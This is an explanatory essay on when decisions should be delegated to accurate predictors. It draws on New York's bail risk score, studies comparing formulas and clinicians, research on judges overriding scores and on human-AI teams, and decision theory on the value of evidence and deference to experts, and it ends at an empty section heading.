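# Which Decisions to Delegate to Accurate Predictors, and Whether Human Commitment Has Value

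## What does it mean to hand a decision to a predictor?

A predictor is any procedure, from a points table to a neural network, that uses facts about a case to forecast an outcome. Courts use predictors to estimate who will miss a court date, and banks use them to estimate who will default on a loan. Some of these procedures forecast better than the people who now make the decisions. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists hold that the better forecaster should decide, while others hold that certain decisions should stay with a person even if that person forecasts less accurately. Judging between these views is hard without knowing which part of a decision a forecast supplies.

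### A bail hearing in New York

Within about a day of an arrest in New York City, a judge may have to decide whether the defendant goes home until trial. By then, staff of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), a nonprofit under contract to the city, have usually interviewed the defendant and calculated a score. Under CJA's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for each of eight factors that applies. For example, a defendant loses six points for a bench warrant in the past year (the order a judge issues when someone fails to turn up), five for having no address and three for having no phone number. A man who had a bench warrant eighteen months ago (minus four), has another case pending (minus three) and has spent less than three years at his last two addresses (minus two) would score 16. By CJA's figures, 72% of people who score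 16 to 18 come to all their court dates.

That 72% is the forecast. The valuation, which the forecast doesn't supply, is a judgment of how bad it would be to release him and have him disappear, compared with holding him for months when he would have returned. The act is releasing or holding him. Two judges can accept the same 72% and still decide differently. A judge who thinks the two errors are equally bad releases anyone who is more likely than not to return. A judge who thinks a missed court date is three times as bad as a needless detention releases only people whose chance of returning is above 75%, and so holds this man.

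In New York, part of the valuation is printed on the form, as a recommendation below the score that depends on both the points and the charge. For a defendant with 16 points and a nonviolent felony charge, the recommendation is release on recognizance, which means release without bail on a promise to return. For a defendant with 16 points and a violent felony charge, it is "consider all options". The forecast chance of returning to court is 72% in both cases. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) reports that people facing violent charges are statistically more likely than others to return. The stricter recommendation reflects an assumption that judges will want more certainty before releasing someone on a violent charge. It also fits a little awkwardly with New York law, which allows judges to set bail to secure a defendant's return to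 court but not to protect the public.

Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York (2020) describe how they set the cutoffs for recommending release in *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment*. They counted the missed court appearances in a sample of 2014 cases, then recommended release for as many people as they could without raising that number, separately for each class of charge. The resulting cutoffs were 12 points for misdemeanors, 16 for nonviolent felonies and 19 for violent felonies. They acknowledge that any such scheme involves policy judgments. The score's tradeoff between release and missed appearances therefore rests on roughly what the city's judges had tolerated a few years earlier, which may or may not be the right standard.

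The choice of cutoffs mattered a great deal. On a standard measure of how well a score ranks people by risk, which runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the new score reached 0.677, against 0.670 for the one it replaced. That small improvement in accuracy cannot explain much of the rise in the share of defendants recommended for release, from 35% to 88%.

### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that match the outcome. If a tool forecasts "will return" or "will not return" for 100 defendants and is right about 80 of them, its accuracy is 80%. High accuracy can be misleading. If 85 of 100 defendants return, forecasting "will return" for everyone is 85% accurate, but it doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants.

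Probability forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. CJA's card gives people with 23 or 24 points a 93% chance of making every court date, which is well calibrated if about 93 in 100 of them do. Calibration doesn't guarantee usefulness either. Giving every defendant in the 85-in-100 city an 85% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

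It also needs to be kept up to date. In the 2014 data behind the score, the appearance rate was 89% for people with 23 or 24 points and 42% for people with three points or fewer. The current card uses the same points table, but those figures are now 93% and 30%, which CJA updated in March 2026 (*Updating the Data*, 2026). A figure can also be accurate for a whole group but misleading for part of it. In the 2014 data, defendants with 12 to 15 points had an appearance rate of 71%, but the rate for women in that group was only 65%.

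### From aid to delegation

Delegating a decision to a predictor means giving it the power to decide what is done. A decision aid is a predictor whose output a person may follow, weigh or ignore. New York's bail score is a decision aid. The judge receives it along with the prosecution's and defense's arguments, and its builders meant it to support judicial discretion and leave the decision with the judge.

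The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang draws the same contrast in *Human in the Loop!* between technology that aids human decisions and technology that replaces them. Her example of an aid is a career app that reports what percentage of people like the user have succeeded as lawyers, and what percentage as graphic designers. The user then deliberates in the ordinary way. But Chang adds that users can also treat the output as settling the matter, ignore it, or do something in between. The line between aid and substitute therefore depends on habits as well as rules, since a judge who signs whatever the card recommends has effectively delegated the decision.

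A default lies between the two. It is a recommendation that takes effect unless someone departs from it. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points table used in many American courts, is an aid that can become a default. *How the PSA Works*, published by the pretrial reform initiative APPR, explains that the table uses nine factors to forecast a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The first two forecasts are scores from 1 to 6, and the third is a warning flag. The scores don't include a recommendation, and APPR stresses that the judge makes the final decision. But local officials then draw up a grid that matches each pair of scores with a presumptive level of supervision. Judges may override the grid, where an override is a person's decision to act against the predictor's recommendation. However, APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises officials to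 limit the kinds of case in which judges do this, since overrides may otherwise become the norm.

How much a recommendation constrains decisions in practice is an empirical question. In New York, Goh and colleagues looked at defendants whom the score recommended for release on recognizance. Judges granted it to 83% of those charged with misdemeanors but only 30% of those charged with violent felonies. They set bail or ordered detention for 41% of the violent felony group. The researchers could not tell whether the judges had consulted the score at all.

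When a decision is fully delegated, nobody reviews the case. Chang thinks this already happens in some areas, since social media algorithms decide what news people read and banks' algorithms have for years decided who qualifies for a mortgage. She therefore thinks it is too late to ban machine substitutes. The usual safeguard is to keep a human "in the loop", but the phrase covers very different arrangements. If a weapon cannot fire until a person starts it, that person still decides whether to attack. A weapon that selects its target and fires unless a person aborts (Chang notes the term "on the loop" for this) has been delegated the decision, and the person's power to override it is useful only to the extent that they have the time and information to use it.

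### What deciding involves

The philosopher James Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) distinguishes two senses of "decide". In the narrow sense, to decide is to select a course of action, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. The broad sense also includes investigating and evaluating the options beforehand. A coin can decide in the narrow sense, and critics at the time held that computers could do no more than that. Moor argued that computers could also decide in the broad sense, citing Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which searched several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, adjusted its scoring weights as it played more games, and eventually beat a champion. He did not think deciding required consciousness, since people make many decisions while driving without being aware of them.

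The bail score is a weaker example of computer decision-making than the checkers program. If the city let the recommendation take effect automatically, the score would select an outcome for every defendant, but researchers would have done most of the evaluating years earlier, when they fixed the cutoffs. Nobody would weigh the two errors for this particular man. Moor concluded that computers should never choose our basic goals and values. Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that this restriction is impossible because values are too intertwined with computer decision-making. The cutoffs at 12, 16 and 19 points are modest evidence for her view, although people chose them.

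Moor also distinguishes the ability to decide, which is competence, from the power to decide, which requires the right position and authority. Many people may have the ability to make an American president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. Delegation transfers power, and demonstrating superior ability is not enough to transfer it. A law professor might judge cases better than the judge on the bench, but that would not give the professor the authority to sentence people. Similarly, even if a predictor would make a decision better, a further argument is needed to show that it should make that decision.

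How to show that a predictor does better depends on whether the standards for the decision are clear or fuzzy, a distinction Moor draws. Under clear standards, every decision is either correct or incorrect. Moor's example is betting on horses, where a bettor who keeps picking winners doesn't need to explain how. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions can't be classified that way, as with choosing a career. Moor argues that justifications must then replace the track record as evidence of competence. He cites MYCIN, an early program that recommended antibiotics and could explain its reasoning. In a preliminary test, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. This figure measures agreement with experts rather than accuracy, because the experts disagreed among themselves about the right treatment in some cases.

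To measure a predictor's accuracy, we count how often its predictions match what happens, which requires an observable outcome and a clear rule for what counts as a match. A career choice lacks both, because a person who became a lawyer never sees the life she would have had as a designer, and even if she could see both lives, people could disagree about which went better. We can always predict something countable instead, such as income at forty, but the accuracy figure then applies only to income at forty.

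Even so, a decision with no clear right answer can depend on a question that has one. Chang's career app could be accurate or inaccurate about how many people like the user succeed as lawyers, once someone has defined success. In bail, a forecast that a defendant will come to court can be right or wrong, but judging whether to hold him also requires deciding how bad each kind of error is. An accuracy figure therefore describes the forecast, and it applies to the decision only if one accepts that weighing of errors. Even the record of who returns to court is incomplete, so the builders of the New York score had to estimate statistically whether defendants whom judges had kept in jail would have returned.

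### Commitment, and the question

Commitment may be something that a person brings to a decision and a forecast does not. The word has at least three meanings in this debate, and arguments that work for one often fail for another.

Internal commitment is putting oneself behind an option by an act of will, without a promise to anyone else. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI reports Ruth Chang's example of choosing a partner. In her view, someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person to spend a life with, whereas for someone who merely drifts into a relationship with him, he remains no better a choice than Tom or Dick. The idea is part of her account of hard choices, in which two options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) illustrates this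 with the choice between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher.

A promise, by contrast, gives the person it is made to a claim on the promiser. At the bail hearing, a defendant released on his own recognizance promises to come back. The 72% is an estimate of how often people like him come back, which is different from his promise to do so.

Strategic commitment is binding one's future conduct in advance so that others, or one's later self, act differently. In theory, a defendant who leaves $5,000 with the court, to be lost if he fails to appear, gives his later self a reason to appear. But according to APPR, adequately designed studies do not show that such deposits improve appearance rates. If they don't, the deposit fails to serve its only purpose. Internal commitment, if Chang is right, could change what a person has reason to do without changing anyone else's behavior.

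That difference is an example of a more general one between value as a means and value for its own sake. If a court keeps its judges because they notice things the card leaves out, their judgment has value as a means to better forecasts, and each improvement in the card reduces that value. A human judge may also be a means to something else, such as defendants' willingness to accept the result, which a better card need not reduce. And running their own lives, or facing a human being when the state judges them, may be worth something to people for its own sake. That value would survive any improvement in the card, though it could still be too small to justify the extra mistakes.

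A fair comparison counts everything the human decision-maker knows. Suppose a judge releases a low-scoring defendant because she has learned that the court date he missed fell on the day of his mother's funeral, and suppose that knowing such things makes her right more often than the score. Delegating to the more accurate party would then mean leaving the decision with her. The question is what could still justify leaving the decision with a person if a predictor forecasts the relevant outcome more accurately than she does, even when she uses everything she knows.

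## How well do algorithms predict, compared with people and with the two together?

The case for delegation depends on the predictor forecasting better than the person who now decides. Researchers have tested versions of this claim since the parole studies of the 1920s. For some outcomes the results are more one-sided than most people expect, and for others no method forecasts well. The comparison also changes when the person sees the predictor's output before deciding.

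### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, a psychologist, doctor or parole official reads the file and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction, a formula or table fixed in advance combines the facts. Meehl found about twenty studies that had used both methods to predict outcomes such as whether someone on parole would stay out of jail. The clinicians had the same information as the formula, and they did not do better in any of the studies.

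The formulas still depended on people. In one early study, psychiatric staff and a formula each predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy. The formula's inputs were rather vague impressions from psychiatrists' ordinary work. The staff probably had an unfair advantage, because a staff meeting later rated how well the patients had done, but the formula was still markedly more accurate. Clinicians could evidently make useful observations but were worse than a formula at combining them.

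Later research also favored formulas. In a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that of 136 studies, no more than 5% favored the clinician. Those studies come from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) that William Grove and colleagues published in 2000. Grove's team found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how they ran the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally good.

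When a formula and a human predict equally well, an institution that wants to save money can choose the formula, since a points table costs less than a psychiatrist. But someone who wants to keep a human decision-maker for other reasons can do so without losing accuracy.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) argues that Meehl's result depends on how he set up the comparison: there are only a few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and the score is an average over many cases. Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 70 of them will stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. An official who expects 30 failures, and picks out 30 people using impressions unrelated to what they later do, will on average be right only 58 times (49 correct predictions of success and nine of failure). To beat the rule,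 the official needs information that the record leaves out. Meehl allowed for this with his example of a broken leg, a rare and decisive fact that no formula includes.

### Why simple formulas do well

A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person's answer depends partly on irrelevant things, such as the previous case or the time of day. A second person reading the same file may also weigh it differently. Psychologists call this unwanted variation "noise".

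Random variation makes a person's forecasts less accurate even when they are right on average. Suppose each defendant has a 72% chance of returning to court, and a forecast's error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for returning, 0 for not). A formula that always predicts 72% has an average error of about 0.20, and nobody with the same information can do better. A judge's estimates might also average 72% but vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If that variation is unrelated to what defendants do, it adds its variance, 0.15² or 0.0225, to her average error, making it about 11% higher than the formula's.

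Most of the skill in building a formula lies in choosing the factors, which people do, and the exact weights matter less. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes (1979) presented evidence that formulas beat clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome from numerical facts, even when every fact counts equally. If each factor moves the score in the right direction and the factors are correlated, changing the weights changes few of the rankings. For example, if New York's bail card took off the same number of points for every risk factor, a defendant with five would still rank below a defendant with one.

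Using more factors doesn't guarantee better predictions. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses more than 130 variables that its owner has not disclosed. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Meehl's finding is therefore a poor reason to trust any particular product, because it concerns formulas that researchers had tested against people on the same cases. A court that buys a score needs the same test of that score.

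### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

In the best-known modern comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on a large set of New York City bail cases heard between 2008 and 2013. The model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small branching rules, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It used only information that judges also had at the hearing.

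Comparing the model with the judges requires knowing what defendants would do if released, but court records show this only for those whom judges did release. If a judge detains a man whom the model would have freed, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court. In this selective-labels problem, the decisions under study determine which outcomes researchers can see. Scoring the model only on released defendants could mislead badly, because judges may have detained the others for good reasons that aren't in the file.

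Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The model then selects ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, so nobody has to guess how a detained defendant would have behaved. If fewer of them miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the model selected defendants better than the strict judge did.

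This comparison can test the detention of more defendants, but not the release of people whom even lenient judges held. Simulating a whole new release policy therefore requires estimates for those people, based on released defendants who look similar on paper. In one such simulation, the model could cut crime (chiefly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Kleinberg and colleagues report that the model could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

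The gains are large, but they are the upper end of what a simulation found. It assumes that the model's ranking decides which defendants are released, and no court has tested this. In a later paper on the same city's judges, covered in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan makes a more guarded estimate that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

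### When judges can overrule the score

Courts that adopt a risk score nearly always let judges depart from it, in the hope that judges will follow the score in ordinary cases and correct it when they know something it leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether this happens in a large mid-Atlantic city with a long-standing risk score, using 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the score in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

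A judge may override the score because she values the outcomes differently rather than predicts them differently, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. If she released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) there would have been if she had released the 85% with the lowest scores. They too faced the selective-labels problem, so they measured how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extended that trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone below a given score.

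On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the score at the same release rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which defendants to release.

Better and worse judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the score about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the score left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also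 put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people, a kind of noise that a formula doesn't have.

The 10% figure is reliable for the judges as a group, but the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones. The city therefore can't reliably choose which judges to let override the score and which to make follow it.

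The study's findings also may not apply to human judgment in general. These judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report, without having spoken to the defendant or either lawyer. The hearing was a video call that generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Angelova and colleagues therefore measured how well a judge improves on a score by reading a file. A judge who questioned the defendant might do better, or might only collect more irrelevant impressions. Older evidence gives little reason to expect an improvement, since a 1966 review found no advantage for clinicians even when they had interviews that the formula lacked.

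Overrides have had mixed results elsewhere. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse employees, and research in which most departures from treatment guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

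Judges may also follow a score partly because it protects them from blame, and not only because they trust the forecast. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Her results fit this explanation: if the defendant commits a crime, the judge was at least following official advice.

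### People and predictors together

Bail is one setting with one kind of tool. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

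The pairs did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever member of the pair was better alone (*g* = −0.23). People can disagree about whether AI assistance "works" because they can use either comparison. A hospital that would never let software decide should care about the first, but the second bears on delegation because it shows what the institution gives up by keeping a person in the decision.

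The average hides a sharp division:

| Experiments in which | Pair compared with its better member (*g*) |
|---|---|
| people chose between set options | −0.27 |
| people created something, such as a text or image | 0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| the person alone beat the AI alone | 0.46 |
| the AI alone beat the person alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one research group illustrate the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

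When there are only two possible answers, overriding the AI improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it. If participants had overridden the AI in ten of every 100 hotel reviews, a fall in accuracy from 73 to 69 percent would mean that they were right in three of those ten and wrong in seven. Someone who is less accurate than the AI overall could still improve on it if she overrode it mostly when it was wrong. The best bail judges seem to do this, but most people in these experiments did not.

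Explanations of the AI's output and statements of its confidence made no significant difference on average, although many designers rely on explanations to make human oversight work. But Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

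Where participants got such feedback, the pairs did somewhat better relative to their better member (*g* = 0.12, against −0.17 without it), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was stronger among experiments that provided explanations (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). This makes sense, since an explanation is hard to use if people never learn when explanations of that kind are wrong. But none of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else fixed, so, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, something else about those studies could explain the difference.

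If they are right, bail is among the decisions where people and algorithms are least likely to work well together. A judge hears about some of the people she released, often months later, and never finds out what the people she detained would have done. The selective-labels problem that researchers face also prevents judges from learning from their mistakes.

Another way to combine the two is to collect the human and AI judgments independently and combine them statistically. Berger and colleagues note that this reliably beats either one alone, but the person gives up the final say. A different approach is to divide the task in advance and give each side the part it does better. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tried this, with an encouraging but statistically inconclusive result.

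### Diagnosis and forecasting

Most of those experiments used AI systems that are now several generations old. Newer systems have attracted the most hope in medicine. The 2025 narrative review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* concludes that clinicians working with AI often do better than either alone. A narrative review doesn't pool results or weigh studies by quality, so this is weaker evidence than the meta-analysis that suggests otherwise.

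Trials support both sides. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The doctors with the model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. Access to the model barely helped the doctors, much as in the hotel-review experiment. However, the cases were written summaries, so someone had already examined the patients and decided which findings to record.

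Combining software with radiologists worked better in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial, which reported its detection results in 2025, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which software first sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists using the new procedure found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. The software did one fixed part of the job and the radiologists did another, which is close to the division of labor that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. In a 2023 experiment cited by Angelova and colleagues, AI predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

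Forecasting world events is a useful test because nobody can look up the answers beforehand. In 2024, ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions about the future, compared language models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters beat the best model. They were still ahead in October 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, projected from the trend that models would match them around the end of 2026. Any claim about who leads will therefore go out of date quickly. The comparison is also with exceptional forecasters, whom institutions rarely have available when they make decisions.

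### Lives that resist prediction

A predictor can beat people and still be inaccurate. In the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues invited researchers to predict six outcomes in a long-running study of American children, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. Of the models built by 160 teams, even the best were not very accurate and predicted only slightly better than a simple benchmark model.

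The teams predicting grades had 12,942 pieces of information about each child's first nine years. They also had the grades of 2,121 children at age fifteen, and had to predict the grades of other children. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best model had an *R*² of 0.19, where 0 means doing no better than guessing the average grade for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Compared with guessing the average, the model's squared error was 19% lower, which made its typical miss only about 10% smaller.

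Lundberg and colleagues divide a predictor's error into two parts. Write *X* for the recorded facts about a child, *Y* for the outcome and *f*(*X*) for the prediction. Then

expected squared error = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²].

The first term is how much outcomes vary among children with identical records. Only different data or a different task can reduce it. The second is how far the prediction is from the average outcome for those children, and more cases or better methods can reduce that.

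The researchers interviewed 40 families from the study to find out where the first kind of error comes from. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term when his grades were measured he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. Bella did badly after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Both events happened after data collection ended, so no analysis of the first nine years could have included them. In other cases the relevant facts could have been collected, but the survey had no questions about them. Lola's grades were better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor got her ready for school each morning.

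More detailed records would include the neighbor, but they would also increase the second kind of error. Even if all 12,942 facts were yes-or-no answers, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived, so a model can't learn by finding enough children with the same record.

Predictions of some outcomes are harder to assess than predictions of grades. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that *R*² is difficult to compare between eviction and layoffs because only 6% of the families in the training data experienced eviction, while 21% experienced a layoff.

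Newer methods may get more predictive information from other kinds of data. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used language models to analyze childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958. It reports predictions of cognition and education close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. An essay may well contain information that survey questions miss. But the results come from one cohort, whose schooling differed a good deal from today's, and they don't show that a model could have foreseen Bella's father's death.

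These results don't show that a teacher or social worker would have predicted the children's lives better. The Challenge compared models only with a simpler model, and people making such predictions face the same unforeseeable events, while their judgments are also noisy. The results do weaken the case for any decision that depends on knowing how a particular child will turn out, whether a person or a model makes it.

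### Where the accuracy premise holds

The premise that algorithms predict at least as well as people is most secure when outcomes arrive soon, recur in large numbers and are clearly recorded, and when the useful facts are already in a file. Missed court dates fit this description well. A tested formula will usually forecast them at least as well as the typical official, and letting that official override it will usually make the forecasts worse. A minority of judges are exceptions, and the size of the formula's advantage is uncertain because missed court dates can be observed only for defendants who were released.

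Whether algorithms predict better than people is contested in diagnosis, because the answer depends heavily on the task. A model may outscore doctors on written cases and still be unable to replace the doctor who examined the patient. In screening, the best-tested arrangement uses both a model and a doctor. The question is also contested in forecasting world events, because models are improving faster than researchers can publish comparisons.

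The premise is false where people are better at the task, as with the bird images, though that can change with the next model. Predictors do not accurately predict the course of a child's life over many years, and whether they do so more accurately than a person who knows the child is mostly untested. For choices such as whether to become a lawyer or a designer, the premise has no clear meaning until someone decides which outcome to count.

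## When does a better prediction make a better decision?

If a predictor forecasts better than a court's judges, the court could have the judges consult it or let it decide. Decision theory strongly supports consulting it. The case for letting it decide also depends on what the judges know, how bad each kind of error is, and whether the predictor forecasts the outcome that matters for the decision.

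### Why free information helps

Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would commit an offense if released, each offense causes 10 units of harm, and each detention causes 3. A judge who can't tell the defendants apart should release them all, because that causes 200 units of harm and detaining them all would cause 300. If a predictor flags ten defendants, all of whom would offend, she can detain those ten and release the rest. The detentions cause 30 units of harm and the ten offenders she releases cause 100, so the total falls to 130.

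The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility, which is the value of an act's possible results weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. Write *H*ᵢ for the possible states of the world, *E*ₖ for the possible results of looking, and *u*ᵢⱼ for the utility of act *j* in state *i*. Then

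Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) P(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) P(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ.

The left side is the expected utility of looking before choosing, and the right side is that of choosing without looking. They differ only in the position of "max". Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result instead of one act for all of them. Looking can't lower expected utility, because she can still ignore the result. It raises expected utility unless the same act is best whatever the result. If each detention lowered utility by 12, for example, the judge would release even people who were certain to offend, so the predictor would be useless to her.

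The proof of Good's theorem assumes that looking at the evidence takes no money, time or effort, and that the person has exact probabilities, updates them correctly and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise probabilities, such as a judge who can say only that a defendant's risk is between 10% and 40%.

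Good's theorem supports giving the judge the forecast as a decision aid, but not delegating the decision to it, since a judge who used the forecast perfectly would do at least as well as the forecast alone. The bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that real judges don't use it perfectly. An argument for delegation therefore has to show that the person adds nothing useful to the forecast, or adds more error than information.

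### Adopting a forecast as one's own

Suppose a predictor has all the evidence a judge has and uses it better. On hearing its forecast, she should then adopt it as her own probability:

P(offense | the forecast is *x*) = *x*.

This is the expert rule. A judge who follows it and detains everyone above a certain risk will detain exactly the people the predictor would detain with the same cutoff. Her review then takes time without changing any decision, so the court might as well delegate.

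Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, show that the rule is too strict for experts who are unsure of themselves. An expert might be only 70% confident that her opinions are the ones the evidence supports. If you assume that they are, you are certain of something she doubts, so you can't share all her opinions. Some philosophers therefore amend the rule: adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that hers were the right ones. But this allows deference to an "expert" who always gives 80% to whichever of two possibilities is false. If she learned that hers were the expert's opinions, she could work out which possibility was true and correct herself, so she passes the amended test even though anyone who let her place a bet would lose it.

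Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring that any decision be made with her probabilities rather than yours. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure. That standard is much more demanding than a higher score on one measure, which is usually all a vendor reports. But you can restrict the test to a particular subject. For example, you might trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

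A predictor can pass this test without being perfectly calibrated. *Local Trust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who is somewhat overconfident when she gives a 75% chance of sun. Someone who had to choose in advance between letting her decide and deciding without her forecast should still let her decide. But someone who hears the forecast first can do better than either. In the essay, the listener's best estimate on hearing "75%" is 70%. If a picnic is worth holding only when the chance of sun is above 72%, Alice would hold it and the listener would rightly cancel. An institution that tracks how often Alice's 75% forecasts come true can make this correction automatically, so a human isn't always needed.

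### Broken legs

The expert rule fails when the person has information the predictor lacks. In Paul Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, but his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the injury should lower the estimate. The formula may be excellent, but it forecasts what people like the professor do, and most of them don't have a broken leg.

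The broken leg is unusually strong evidence, so it doesn't justify overrides in general, even though almost any official can think of a similar case. A 90% chance that the professor goes to the movies means odds of 9 to 1. To make staying home more likely than going, a new fact must be more than nine times as common on evenings when such people stay home as on evenings when they go. A broken leg easily meets that standard. If the professor only looked tired, and tiredness is twice as common on evenings at home, the odds would fall to 9 to 2. He would still have an 82% chance of going, so the forecast should still be that he goes.

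The same calculation applies in court. If a defendant has a 72% chance of returning, the odds that he will return are about 2.6 to 1. To expect him to miss court instead, the judge needs a fact that is more than 2.6 times as common among people who miss court as among people who return. A bad impression at a five-minute video hearing is unlikely to be that informative. The fact must also be one that the prediction doesn't already include. New York's card already takes off points for having no phone number, so a judge who marks a defendant down for that reason counts it twice.

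People may also overestimate how often they find real exceptions because they remember their successes and rarely learn about their failures. Facts as decisive as a broken leg are probably much rarer than the overrides in Angelova's study. A court that wants to keep allowing overrides for such facts could require judges to record the fact behind each one and later check how those cases turned out. It could then add to the formula any facts that proved useful.

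### Accuracy and the cost of errors

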